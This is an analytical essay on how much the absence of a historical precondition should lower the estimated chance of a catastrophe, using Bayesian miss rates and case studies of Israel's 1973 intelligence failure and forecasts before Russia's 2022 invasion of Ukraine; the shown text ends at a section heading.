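# How reliable is arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely because its historical preconditions are absent

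## The argument from missing preconditions and how to measure it

The argument from missing preconditions is the inference that a catastrophe is unlikely because a condition that preceded earlier catastrophes is absent. People have reasoned this way about wars, including Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and about finance, including the East Asian financial crisis of 1997 and American housing and banks between 2005 and 2023. They have also reasoned this way about disease, including Ebola in West Africa and the United States in 2014, the influenza pandemic of 2009, and COVID-19. Some of these reassurances proved correct and others did not. People also use the argument in debates about artificial intelligence, saying that AI systems lack something they would need to cause a disaster.

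Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past catastrophes of this kind had condition P.
2. P is absent now.
3. So a catastrophe of this kind is unlikely.

Calling P a precondition here means only that it was in place before past catastrophes, whether or not they needed it. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, and few people who argue this way would claim it does. The important question is how far the absence of P should lower the probability of a catastrophe.

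An argument from a missing precondition P can reach a true conclusion without providing much evidence for it. Suppose a crash happens in one year out of ten. Then "no crash this year" is a good bet whether or not P is present, and someone who predicted it every year without checking anything would be right nine times in ten. The argument should be judged only by how much checking for P changes the probability of a crash.

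### Three readings of a precondition

A sentence such as "there has never been a crash without a credit boom" can mean at least three things, some of which justify much more reassurance than others.

Calling P a precondition may mean only that P was present in every past case, when nobody has shown that it helped cause any of them. In *A System of Logic* (1843), which set out rules for inferring causes from cases, John Stuart Mill imagined two great artists whose upbringings had only one circumstance in common. That circumstance did not necessarily make them great, because many things can produce a great artist and these two may have had different causes. Mill called this difficulty the plurality of causes, and he thought it made comparing a few cases with the same outcome useful for little beyond suggesting ideas to test in some other way.

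Or P may be a condition of one causal pathway, one particular chain of events leading to the catastrophe. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie gives the example of a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have started the fire without flammable material nearby and the absence of a suitably placed sprinkler. The house could also have burned without a short circuit, for example if somebody had knocked over a lighted oil stove. The short circuit was a necessary part of one combination of conditions that was enough for a fire, and there were other such combinations. An owner who has just had the house rewired therefore has reason to think a fire is less likely, but can't rule out one started by the stove.

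On the strongest reading, P is a necessary condition, meaning the catastrophe cannot happen by any route without it. Fire, for example, needs fuel. If P is necessary and really is absent, the catastrophe is impossible for as long as P stays absent, and the argument is conclusive.

Political scientists call the possibility of several routes to one outcome equifinality; Bennett and Elman (2006) list it among the features that many students of individual cases expect of the social world. Mahoney and Goertz (2006), in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, write a typical explanation of this kind as a formula with two routes:

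(A and B and not-C) or (A and C and D and E)

A appears in both routes, so it is necessary. B appears in one, so its absence rules out only that route. C has to be present for the second route and absent for the first. An analyst who had studied only catastrophes of the second type would list C as a precondition and be reassured by its absence, even though the first type requires that absence.

Some claims in the study of war are claims of strict necessity. Mahoney and Goertz point out that the thesis that democracies do not fight one another implies that a war between two states requires at least one non-democracy. But a condition can look necessary merely because nothing has yet taken its place. Mackie also allowed that an indispensable part of one combination of conditions may be replaceable by something else that completes the same combination. With such a substitute, the catastrophe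 can occur even though the historical precondition is absent.

### The miss rate

The three readings imply different miss rates. The miss rate is the share of catastrophes that occurred although P was absent, which one can in principle count. If P is a necessary condition, the miss rate is zero. If P is a condition of only one pathway, the miss rate is the share of catastrophes that occur by other pathways. If P has merely accompanied past catastrophes, the miss rate so far is a coincidence, and there is no particular reason to expect it to stay the same.

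Bayes' theorem connects the miss rate to the probability that people want to know. Write C for a catastrophe in a given period. In the formula, P before a bracket means "the probability of", and P inside a bracket is the precondition:

P(C | no P) = P(no P | C) × P(C) / P(no P)

The left side is the chance of a catastrophe given that P is absent. On the right, P(no P | C) is the miss rate, and P(C) is the base rate, meaning how often the catastrophe happens whether or not P is present. P(no P) is how often P is absent across all periods, including those without a catastrophe.

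If the base rate is 10%, then out of 1,000 periods, 100 end in catastrophe and 900 are quiet. Suppose P is absent in 60% of the quiet periods, or 540. If the miss rate is 20%, P is also absent before 20 of the catastrophes. An observer who sees no P is then in one of 560 periods, 20 of which end in catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe is 20/560, or about 3.6%. The table shows the result for other miss rates.

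| Miss rate | Catastrophes without P | Quiet periods without P | Chance of catastrophe when P is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 540 | 0% |
| 20% | 20 | 540 | 3.6% |
| 36% | 36 | 540 | 6.3% |
| 60% | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| 80% | 80 | 540 | 12.9% |

With a miss rate of 20%, the argument cuts the estimated risk by almost two thirds. At 36%, it cuts the estimate by a little over a third. At 60%, P is missing as often before catastrophes as in quiet times, so its absence isn't evidence either way, and above 60% its absence raises the estimated risk. Changing only the miss rate in this example was enough to take the argument from conclusive to useless. Later sections cover the miss rates that researchers have measured.

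The miss rate also limits how much the absence of P can lower the probability of a catastrophe. Learning that P is absent multiplies the odds by the miss rate divided by the share of quiet periods that lack P. Because that share cannot exceed 100%, a miss rate of 20% can reduce the odds to a fifth of their earlier value at most. In the example, the probability cannot fall below about 2.2%, however rare P is in quiet periods.

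Quiet periods therefore matter too, and a list of past disasters leaves them out. The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon makes this point in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) about the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign threats helped to bring about the great social revolutions. Barbara Geddes, another political scientist, tested the theory on Latin America and found six defeats in war or losses of territory, one of which was followed by revolution, in Bolivia. Two more revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came with no defeat in the preceding twenty years. The theory fails as a claim about a necessary condition, since two of the three revolutions lacked the precondition. Sekhon replies that one revolution in six defeats is still a much higher rate than two in all the undefeated periods of Latin American history, so the same data support the theory if it is a claim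 about probabilities.

Both can be right, and the combination often misleads people, because a good warning sign may offer little reassurance when it is absent. Three revolutions are far too few to estimate anything from, but taken at face value they give a miss rate of two thirds, so the absence of a defeat could lower the odds of revolution by a third at most, while a defeat would raise them many times over.

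Loosening the definition of P to include the catastrophes it missed can also make it include more quiet periods. Geddes considered this problem for revolutions. A measure of foreign threat broad enough to include Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 would also include dozens of cases with no revolution. In the worked example, a looser definition might reduce the miss rate from 20% to 5%, but also reduce the share of quiet periods without P from 60% to 15%. The chance of catastrophe when P is absent would still be 3.6%, and observers could use the argument much less often.

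The formula also assumes that people can tell whether P is absent, and they can be wrong. Sekhon notes that rules of inference like Mill's hold only if there is a single possible cause, the cause always produces its effect, and there are no measurement errors. People who miss a necessary condition because it is hidden will be falsely reassured, just as they would be by the absence of a condition that was never necessary.

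### What a few past cases can establish

People who use the argument can seldom cite a miss rate. They usually have only a short record in which every past catastrophe had P, so the observed miss rate is zero out of n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed the same problem for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of operations. It gives a rule of thumb that if something has not happened in n patients, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule works for n above about 30, but historians of catastrophe rarely have that many cases.

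An older rule, from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, can be used for smaller numbers. It starts by treating every miss rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. After n catastrophes that all had P, the chance that the next one lacks it is then 1/(n+2), which is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with P and one without. That chance is 1/7, or 14%, after five catastrophes that all had P, and 1/22, or 4.5%, after twenty.

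Those figures are averages over possible miss rates, and the range around them is wide. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that n independent catastrophes all had P is (1 − m)ⁿ. For five cases, that chance stays above 5% until m reaches 45%, so a perfect record of five is compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with almost half of such catastrophes happening without P. For twenty cases, the upper bound on m is 14%.

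In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue for putting the average estimate of a rate, rather than its upper bound, into Bayes' formula. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the 3/n upper bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the average, which they put at 1 in 14,000 after consulting medical experts, gave 5.3%, so the supposedly conservative bound had made the illness look about a third as likely. An upper bound is useful for judging how bad a rate might be, but a single forecast needs the average. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds in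 one calculation.

With Laplace's averages, a perfect record of five cases lowers the worked example's 10% base rate to about 2.6%, and a perfect record of twenty lowers it to about 0.8%. That is a substantial reduction from very little history, and it counts in the argument's favour. At the upper bound for five cases, though, the figure would be 7.7%, which is hardly reassuring.

The averages also depend on where one starts. Winkler and colleagues show that several starting points which statisticians regard as neutral give very different averages when the count is zero. For five cases, Laplace's starting point gives 14% and a standard alternative gives 8%. They recommend using what one knows. Someone who can describe two plausible routes to the catastrophe that bypass P should begin with a higher miss rate. If that person starts at 30%, held about as firmly as ten past cases would justify,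 five further cases with P lower the estimate only to 20%.

Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article on case studies, defends looking only at cases where the outcome occurred. Dion argues that this is the right way to test a necessary condition, because only a catastrophe without P could refute the claim that P is necessary. Dion then gives even odds to two hypotheses, that P is necessary and that P would be present half the time anyway. One catastrophe with P raises the probability that P is necessary from 50% to 67%, and five raise it above 95%.

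On Dion's assumptions, the chance that a sixth catastrophe lacks P is about 1.5%, against Laplace's 14% from the same five cases. The gap arises entirely because Dion gives strict necessity a 50% chance before seeing any data, while Laplace's rule treats it as one point on a continuous scale, with no probability of its own. A short record is therefore strong evidence for someone with independent grounds for thinking that the catastrophe cannot happen without P, and much weaker evidence for someone whose only reason for thinking so is the record itself. Even on Dion's assumptions, many more cases are needed when P is common. If P would be present 90% of the time anyway, it takes 28 cases to reach the same confidence.

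### When the next case is unlike the last

All of these calculations assume that past and future catastrophes come from the same distribution. They also assume that past catastrophes are independent of each other, but five crises in one regional panic are not. Mill similarly argued that once there are enough cases to rule out coincidence, more cases of the same sort add nothing, while a single case that differs from the rest in some respect can eliminate a rival explanation.

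When a catastrophe involves people, their responses to earlier ones can break the assumption. Berg and Pattillo, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, note in their 1999 test, *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, that policymakers tend to respond to the most obvious indicators from the previous crisis. If they suppress P, the crises that still happen come by other routes. The base rate may well fall, but the miss rate rises just when everyone can see that P is gone. Circumstances also change, so a model fitted to countries that restrict capital flows may not work once capital moves freely. Mahoney and Goertz similarly allow that an explanation built from a few cases may need another route for each new case.

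### Preconditions chosen in hindsight

The calculations so far assume that someone named P before checking the record. In practice, people usually look at past catastrophes and call whatever they had in common the precondition. This makes the record look like stronger evidence for the precondition than it is, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose there have been five catastrophes, and an unrelated trait is present half the time. The chance that all five had it is 1 in 32. An analyst who checks 30 unrelated traits like this has about a 61% chance of finding at least one with a perfect record. Laplace's rule would give that trait a miss rate of 14%, but the true rate is 50%. In the worked example, where the trait is absent in half of quiet periods, the analyst would lower the risk from 10% to about 3% when it should stay at 10%. Traits that are usually present are even more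 likely to mislead, since one present 80% of the time has a one-in-three chance of a perfect record over five cases. Twenty cases offer much better protection, because a trait present half the time would have a perfect record only about once in a million.

Berg and Pattillo tested whether preconditions found in one set of crises predict the next. They took three models built before 1997, re-estimated them on the data available up to then, and compared their forecasts with what happened that year. One came from a study by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco of how hard the Mexican crisis of 1994 had hit 20 countries. It combined overvalued currencies, lending booms, low reserves and weak fundamentals, and it accounted for 69% of the variation among those countries. None of the versions of it that Berg and Pattillo tried forecast 1997 well, and the best accounted for 5% of the variation in how countries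 ranked.

A second model, which began with 15 candidate indicators and raised an alarm when enough of them crossed a threshold, did better than chance. But the absence of an alarm was only weak evidence that no crisis was coming. A crisis followed within two years in 24% of the observations without an alarm, compared with about 27% of all observations.

The obvious safeguard is to fix the list of preconditions before the cases that test it. Berg and Pattillo insist on this and give an example of how easy it is to fail to do so. In 1998 Tornell published a slightly revised version of the first model. Fitted to the 1994 crisis alone, it appeared to forecast the 1997 crisis well, but Tornell had made the revisions after the 1997 crisis.

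## Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973

In 1973 Israeli military intelligence judged an Egyptian attack unlikely because a precondition for it was missing. Its analysts had learned of this precondition from a spy close to the Egyptian president, rather than inferring it from past wars in hindsight, and for some years it described fairly accurately what Egypt was waiting for.

Israel had taken the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of 1967, and Israeli and Egyptian troops had faced each other across the Suez Canal ever since. On the afternoon of 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked together. Five Egyptian infantry divisions began crossing the canal against 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts, and 1,400 Syrian tanks advanced on 177 Israeli ones, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the intelligence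 failure. About four fifths of Israel's army were reservists, who needed at least two days' notice but got a few hours. The war killed 2,656 Israelis.

The government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice, to find out what had gone wrong. In its interim report the Agranat Commission (1974) gave as its first reason the intelligence officers' "obdurate adherence" to a belief that they called the conception, or the Concept. It had two parts:

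1. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its main airfields.
2. Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked at the same time.

In practice, the first part meant that Egypt would not attack without long-range bombers and Scud missiles, which only the Soviet Union was likely to supply. The second part held that Syria would not attack without Egypt, so the absence of those weapons seemed to rule out a major war on either front.

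### Where the Concept came from

Ashraf Marwan was the son-in-law of Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser and later a close aide to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. In 1969 he offered his services to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and later gave it Egypt's complete order of battle and its plans for crossing the Suez Canal. According to Brookings, Marwan reported that Sadat would not attack without Arab partners and a way to counter Israeli air superiority. Sadat wanted bombers that could hit Israeli aircraft on the ground, and Scud missiles that could threaten Tel Aviv to deter Israel from bombing Cairo.

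Israeli leaders added their own broader belief that the Arab states would not start a war they were bound to lose, but the core of the Concept came from Egypt. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) calls it "an intelligence gem" that Marwan had taken from real discussions and documents in Cairo. Analysts only had to watch whether the weapons arrived, and they did not expect more strike aircraft to reach Egypt before 1974 or 1975.

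The military balance made all this easy to believe. Israeli pilots had destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground in 1967, and in January 1970 they bombed the Egyptian heartland at will. Gawrych writes in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a US Army study, that Israeli pilots flew about 200 hours a year, compared with 70 for Egyptian pilots, and that the Soviets had refused to sell Egypt their more advanced MiG-23s and Tu-22s.

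Israeli analysts expected Egypt to hold off attacking until it had better weapons, and most of Egypt's own generals wanted to wait. When Sadat met them in January 1972, the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, argued that the air force could not challenge Israel's. The army expected 17,000 casualties from crossing the canal, and Sadiq thought that holding a strip of the far bank would bring no political gain to justify them. He wanted to wait until Egypt could win a decisive battle.

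Inside information of this kind is better evidence than a trait shared by a few past wars, because it includes the reason the missing condition matters. But it goes out of date faster. The Concept described what one president thought he needed, and he could change his mind without acquiring any aircraft.

### Forecasts that came true

Sadat had declared 1971 a "year of decision" but did not go to war that year. Late in 1972, new warnings led the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, to call a consultation. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, expected local shooting along the canal, not a full-scale war. Military intelligence put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal in 1973 at "close to zero", and the winter passed without an attempt.

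In April 1973 Marwan sent the code word for imminent war and said that it would begin in mid-May. He added that Libyan and Algerian aircraft, the longer-range type that Sadat had wanted, were on their way to Egypt. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, nevertheless told the government on 24 April that Egypt knew it was the weaker side and that the likelihood of its opening fire in May was "very small". INSS's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* quotes his words from the minutes. The army called up some reserves anyway, but Egypt did not attack in May, as Zeira had expected.

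Successes like these should have raised confidence in the Concept only slightly. Suppose each of the two scares had a one in five chance of ending in war if the Concept was wrong, and no chance if it was right. Even if the Concept was wrong, there was a 64% chance that both scares would pass without war. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the Concept should have ended with about 61%.

Zeira may also have been right in May for reasons that had little to do with bombers. Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, finds no real Egyptian preparations for a war that month and thinks the alarm was probably meant to pressure American diplomats. Even so, the success influenced the Israeli government. On 3 October, Aryeh Shalev, head of research in military intelligence, reminded Meir that his side had been right in May and told her that the risk of war was again low.

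The May exercise had left Egypt better placed to attack. When it ended, the bridging equipment, the anti-aircraft missiles and many of the artillery units stayed near the canal.

### A smaller war

By then the Concept was months out of date. Sadat had decided in the second half of 1972 that Egypt could not wait the five to ten years the army wanted, because the public was restless and the economy could not stay on a war footing. At a stormy meeting on 24 October 1972, he pressed his commanders to prepare for a limited war. He then dismissed Sadiq and several other senior officers, and appointed a war minister who would carry out the plan.

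Egypt planned to cross the canal, take a strip of the east bank and hold it. Sadat did not expect to defeat the Israeli army, and he never mentioned defeating it as a goal in his written orders of 1 and 5 October 1973, which Gawrych reproduces. He wanted to inflict losses heavy enough to shake Israel's belief that its strength made negotiation unnecessary, and to bring the United States into the dispute. Ofer Israeli, a political scientist, quotes Sadat telling Nasser years earlier that recapturing "even four inches of Sinai territory" and holding it would change the whole situation.

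The idea was already public. In 1969 Nasser's confidant Muhammad Heikal had described such a battle in the newspaper *al-Ahram*. He wrote that it would push the Israelis back, perhaps by only a few kilometres, and eventually change American policy.

Even a small war required some protection from Israeli aircraft. Instead of bombers, Egypt had Soviet anti-aircraft missiles massed near the canal. These could shield troops on the far bank but not much beyond it, which limited the size of the war. Marwan described the plan to the head of the Mossad on the night before the attack, and Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* translates the resulting message. The Egyptian army would advance about 10 kilometres under the cover of the missiles and then try to hold its ground.

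Egypt also had a rough replacement for the Scuds. If Israel bombed deep inside Egypt, Marwan said, older Tu-16 bombers would fly in low from the sea and fire missiles at Tel Aviv. Syria's attack would divide the Israeli air force between two fronts. According to Israeli, Sadat also counted on the superpowers to step in before Egypt suffered a crushing defeat.

So Egypt needed the missing weapons to win a full war over Sinai, but the Israelis had assumed it needed them to start any war. That assumption depended on another, that Egypt would not fight unless it could win. Cohen and Davis, in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, trace the American failure to the same premise. American intelligence analysts had noted in an estimate that Sadat believed fighting would draw the superpowers into a settlement, which was a motive for starting a war that Egypt expected to lose. Yet on 6 October,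 the day Egypt attacked, the CIA listed the signs of an attack in a bulletin and concluded that one would make little sense.

The Israelis had judged the balance of forces fairly well. They recovered within days, crossed the canal themselves and cut off an Egyptian army. But they had judged who would win a war, which did not settle whether Egypt would start one. Egypt got Sinai back under the peace treaty of 1979, and few historians think it would have come when it did without the war. The difference between the conditions for success and the conditions for an attempt matters again in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

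Marwan seems to have understood that Egypt could attack even if war was illogical. When the head of the Mossad asked him on 5 October what logic there was in going to war then, he replied that it made no sense, but he put the chance of an attack the next day at 99%.

### Whether the Scuds had arrived

A defender of the Concept could argue, with some justification, that it failed only because its condition had been met without the analysts noticing. The Soviets did send Scuds to Egypt in 1973, although historians disagree about when. Oren says early summer, Brookings says August, and Gawrych says mid-September and describes the number as small. Israeli intelligence officers argued about whether the missiles had arrived and who controlled them, and wrongly concluded that Egypt probably could not use them yet. Sadat mentioned the Scuds publicly during the war to deter Israel from attacking Egyptian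 cities. Libya had also lent Egypt some longer-range aircraft, with restrictions on their use.

But the timing counts against this defence. Sadat chose a limited war in October 1972, well before any source dates the arrival of the Scuds. Even on 5 October 1973, Marwan reported that Egypt's new ground-to-ground missiles were not yet operational and would play no part in the attack. Twelve Egyptian pilots were in the Soviet Union learning to fly the MiG-23, and Sadat had refused his air force commander's request to bring them home. A president who thought he needed those aircraft probably would not have started the war while the pilots were still training.

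The Scuds may have made Sadat more confident that Israel would spare Cairo. At most, Egypt had met part of the condition, and its plan of attack did not depend on that part. The analysts misjudged how far the Scuds met the condition, but their larger error was assuming that Egypt needed them.

Israeli intelligence also had a chance to correct the larger error. According to Brookings, Marwan, the source of the original condition, told the Mossad some time after April that Sadat now thought anti-aircraft missiles would give enough cover to cross the canal and advance five miles, which meant the condition no longer applied.

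### How the warnings lost their force

On the evening of 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see Meir. He had just met Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, in Cairo. He told her that neither would put up with the situation much longer, and that a very sensitive source in Syria had described the Syrian army as ready and in position to attack. When Meir asked whether Egypt would join in, he said, "I think they will cooperate." He gave no date, and probably did not know one.

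Zusia Keniezer, an intelligence officer who specialised in Jordan, was listening from another room and concluded that war with both countries was coming. Shalev called him an alarmist. The next day Dayan, Zeira and Shalev agreed that the king's warning was vague and probably guesswork. Dayan did take one precaution by sending tanks to the Golan, and they helped save the Israeli position there.

Over the following ten days the officers found a harmless explanation for almost everything they saw:

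| Sign | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|
| Egypt moved reservists, ammunition and bridging equipment to the canal | An exercise like earlier ones, due to end on 7 October |
| Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring | Fear of an Israeli attack after an air battle on 13 September in which Syria lost 13 aircraft |
| Syria had 31 anti-aircraft batteries near the front, up from 2 | The same |
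| Soviet aircraft flew diplomats' and advisers' families out of both countries on 5 October | None that fitted, but the estimate stayed at "low probability" |

Some of this was reasonable, because Egypt regularly held large exercises and one more was weak evidence of war. David Elazar, the chief of staff, later told the commission that this was not the first such drill and that military intelligence knew what one looked like, according to testimony published by Ynet.

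Israeli analysts made the mistake of assessing the signs one at a time. If three independent signs are each three times as likely before an attack as in a quiet week, seeing all three multiplies the odds of an attack by 27, which raises a 1% chance to about 21%. The Egyptian and Syrian build-ups needed separate innocent explanations, both of which had to be true, and neither explained why the Soviets were evacuating families.

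The two parts of the Concept made it harder to combine the evidence, because officers could dismiss strong evidence about Syria based on a belief about Egypt. Hussein's best information was about Syria. But according to the Concept, Syria would not attack without Egypt, and Egypt was waiting for weapons, so the Syrian tanks had to be there for defence.

Confidence in the Concept also discouraged people from collecting evidence that might have refuted it. Zeira chose not to switch on some sensitive listening equipment in the days before the war, and the Agranat Commission criticised him for failing to use measures that could have revealed more. He had also assured the army that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves. The army relied on this assurance and prepared no detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with regular troops alone.

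### How much the Concept was to blame

Several historians think the commission put too much weight on the intelligence estimate. Kipnis argues that the important choices were political. In March 1973 Henry Kissinger, then the American national security adviser, proposed talks in which Egypt would regain sovereignty over Sinai while Israeli forces stayed at key points there for a long transition. Meir refused. At a meeting on 18 April she and Dayan discussed Egypt's threats on the assumption that war would come sooner or later. A third minister, Israel Galili, pointed out that negotiating might prevent it. They agreed to tell the rest of the government about the danger of war, but not about the option of negotiating.

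Kipnis also argues that Meir had promised Kissinger that Israel would not strike first. In his view, this promise and her wish to avoid a visible crisis ruled out both a pre-emptive attack and a full mobilisation, whatever military intelligence believed. The evidence supports him on the pre-emptive attack. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that by the morning of 6 October Meir was almost sure that war was coming, and that she still told the American ambassador Israel would not strike first.

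Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* (2023) describes how Marwan's message raised the estimate of war from low probability to near certainty, after which the army began calling up its reserves. The commission praised Meir for ordering a full mobilisation that morning despite the political drawbacks. Since she acted within hours of a clear warning, a higher estimate two days earlier would probably have led to an earlier call-up.

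Kipnis also reports that Meir and Dayan thought Sadat would wait for the diplomacy Kissinger had planned for after the Israeli election at the end of October. In an INSS study of a speech Dayan gave in July 1973, Zaki Shalom finds other reassuring beliefs, including that the superpowers did not want a war and that Arab societies were too weak to fight one well. The inference from the missing bombers was one of several reasons for the low estimate of the chance of war, so correcting that inference alone might not have changed the estimate.

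Oren disputes that the Israelis held a rigid doctrine. He argues that every intelligence service needs working assumptions and that the Israelis were debating theirs. The more damaging belief was that the standing army could stop an attack by itself. About 36 hours before the war, he says, Israel's leaders set aside the estimate that war was unlikely and assumed that an attack might come, but still did not call up the reserves. This account fits Elazar's admission on the eve of the war, quoted in Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'*, that he lacked sufficient proof that Egypt and Syria did not intend to attack.

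Shalev likewise told the commission that he had treated the Concept flexibly and reconsidered it from time to time. The commissioners reviewed his department's papers and found that his assessments had never departed from it. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack. Some officers were probably more open to doubt than the commission acknowledged, but their official estimate hardly changed in the year after Sadat changed his plan.

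Marwan's loyalty is also disputed. Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy* summarises a 2025 investigation by the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*, which concluded that he had worked for Egypt all along and had fed Israel false dates and reassurances. The Mossad called this baseless, and the article *A Question of Loyalty* had earlier examined and rejected the same theory. If he was a double agent, Israel was relying on Egypt for information about what Egypt needed before it would attack. But Egypt did not simply invent the Concept, since Sadiq and most of the generals really did want to wait. Marwan also told the Israelis, months before the war, that Sadat had decided to manage without the bombers, which an agent trying to preserve their belief in the Concept would have had little reason to do.

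## Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

In January 2022 several groups of analysts judged a full Russian invasion of Ukraine unlikely because Russia did not yet have what it would need. They looked at troops, headquarters and field hospitals, rather than relying on a spy as Israel's analysts had in 1973, and their descriptions were mostly accurate.

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and backed separatists in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, from then on. It massed troops near the border in the spring of 2021, withdrew many of them over the summer, and began another build-up in the autumn. American officials started to warn that Russia might invade. It did so on 24 February 2022, and part of its army drove south from Belarus towards Kyiv, the capital.

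### Two forecasts from one list

The Center for Defense Strategies, a Ukrainian think tank, set out the argument in detail. Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and Pavliuchyk, in *How likely is large-scale war in Ukraine?*, described the position on 23 January. They listed what a full invasion would require and found these things missing:

- several hundred thousand troops (they counted about 127,000, no more than in the previous April)
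- strategic reserves, and a mobilisation to fill them
- a wartime command system that Russia had set up and tested
- mobile hospitals and staffed medical units

They concluded from this that a large-scale operation could not take place for at least two or three weeks and was unlikely at any time in 2022. The invasion came 32 days after 23 January, so the short-term forecast was right and the long-term one was wrong.

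The short forecast was that Ukraine was fairly safe for some weeks, because Russia would need that long to bring up the missing items. The long forecast covered the remaining 342 days of the year, a period at least sixteen times as long, and three of the four military reasons for it were again things that Russia lacked in January. Yet Zagorodnyuk and his co-authors had themselves described four ways Russia could add troops. One was to send them to Belarus for exercises, which Russia was already doing.

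A forecast for the whole year required a reason to think that Russia would not fill the gaps in its preparations. The forecasters argued that an invasion was a gamble with "no chance of a positive outcome for Russia", and that Putin would not take it if he could still think rationally. The year-long forecast therefore depended mostly on a judgment about Putin, which evidence about field hospitals could not support.

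They wrote that a large-scale offensive operation in 2022 seemed unlikely, which was wrong. Their headline conclusion is easier to defend because it was about an invasion "capturing most or all of Ukraine", which Russia never achieved.

### How fast the gaps closed

The same group reported in a 12 February update that Russia had supplied two of the missing items in 20 days (Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2022, *Can Ukraine really be invaded?*).

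| Requirement | 23 January | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred thousand troops | About 127,000 | About 147,000 |
| Wartime command | Not set up or tested | Joint system working in Russia and Belarus |
| Medical support | No sign of readiness | Medical units with the troops |
| Strategic reserves and mobilisation | None seen | No significant measures |

They nevertheless kept their general assessment. They thought the force in the north was now "theoretically sufficient" for an attack on Kyiv, but called the attack unlikely because it was too risky.

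Russia could supply the command system and the medical units quickly because it already had staff officers and hospitals and only had to move them. Assembling troops took longer. Euromaidan Press' *Full-scale invasion of Ukraine still unlikely, yet local escalation probable* (2022) puts the Center's count for November 2021 at 94,000 troops. If the Center's counts are comparable, Russia was adding about 1,000 people a day between 23 January and 12 February, and at that pace would have reached 300,000 in July. Reserves took even longer, as Russia did not order a mobilisation until September 2022, seven months after it attacked.

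The absence of the four requirements therefore gave false reassurance. Russia took only weeks to put in place the command system and the hospitals, which may well have been necessary, and it attacked without the huge army and the reserves, which would have taken many months to assemble.

Students of military warning knew about the first problem long before 2022. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, cite a 1980s review by Douglas Nicoll, a British intelligence official. Nicoll found that planning and training for an attack may last up to a year, while mobilisation and deployment "may be quite short". The order can come a few hours before the attack. An observer checking for preparations a month before an invasion should therefore expect some to be missing.

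The miss rate depends on when one looks. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of invading armies lack field hospitals on the eve of the attack and 70% lack them a month earlier, and that hospitals are absent at either time in 95% of cases where no attack is coming. Someone who starts with a 30% estimate of the chance of invasion should lower it to about 2% after finding no hospitals on the eve, but only to 24% after finding none a month ahead.

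### Other analysts who were reassured

An analyst writing for the Lowy Institute (2022), an Australian think tank, compared Russia's 127,000 troops with a reported 125,000 Ukrainian troops in the east and thought an invasion would take at least three times as many. The same article predicted that Russian forces would advance rapidly if they did attack. The two claims are consistent only if the larger force was needed to hold the country afterwards, and an attacker can invade without having enough troops for that.

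Kagan, Clark and colleagues (2022) at the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, forecast in *Putin’s Likely Course of Action in Ukraine* on 27 January that Russia would not try to conquer all of Ukraine that winter. They expected it to move openly into the occupied Donbas by mid-February, perhaps with air and missile strikes on the rest of the country. They looked at how Russia had organized its troops, which was better evidence than the total number. In the south, Russia had moved whole regiments and brigades and exercised them together. In the north, it had assembled single battalions from many different units, and these battalions had trained little as a larger force.

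They also argued that this mattered because Putin had chosen when to mobilise and could choose when to attack, so he did not have to start before the northern force was ready. That is a good argument if Putin meant the same thing by "ready" as they did. They noted that the northern units still had time to organise and practise, and promised to watch for signs of this.

In Clingendael Spectator's *Misreading signs of Putin’s war preparation in Ukraine* (2022), military analyst Sim Tack inferred that in late 2021 Russia had no plan to invade. Its military presence in November and December had stayed below the level of the previous spring, and the secret call-up of reserves alleged by American sources never took place. Tack thought it unlikely that Russia had formed a plan since, so he concluded that the large movements into Belarus in January were probably a bargaining move. A larger buildup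 was under way by then, but its absence in late 2021 still shaped how he interpreted it.

He also observed that much of the extra force near Ukraine was equipment whose crews had gone home. He took this as a sign of low urgency. But crews can travel much faster than tanks, so Russia had already done the slow part of the deployment.

### What the Americans and British had

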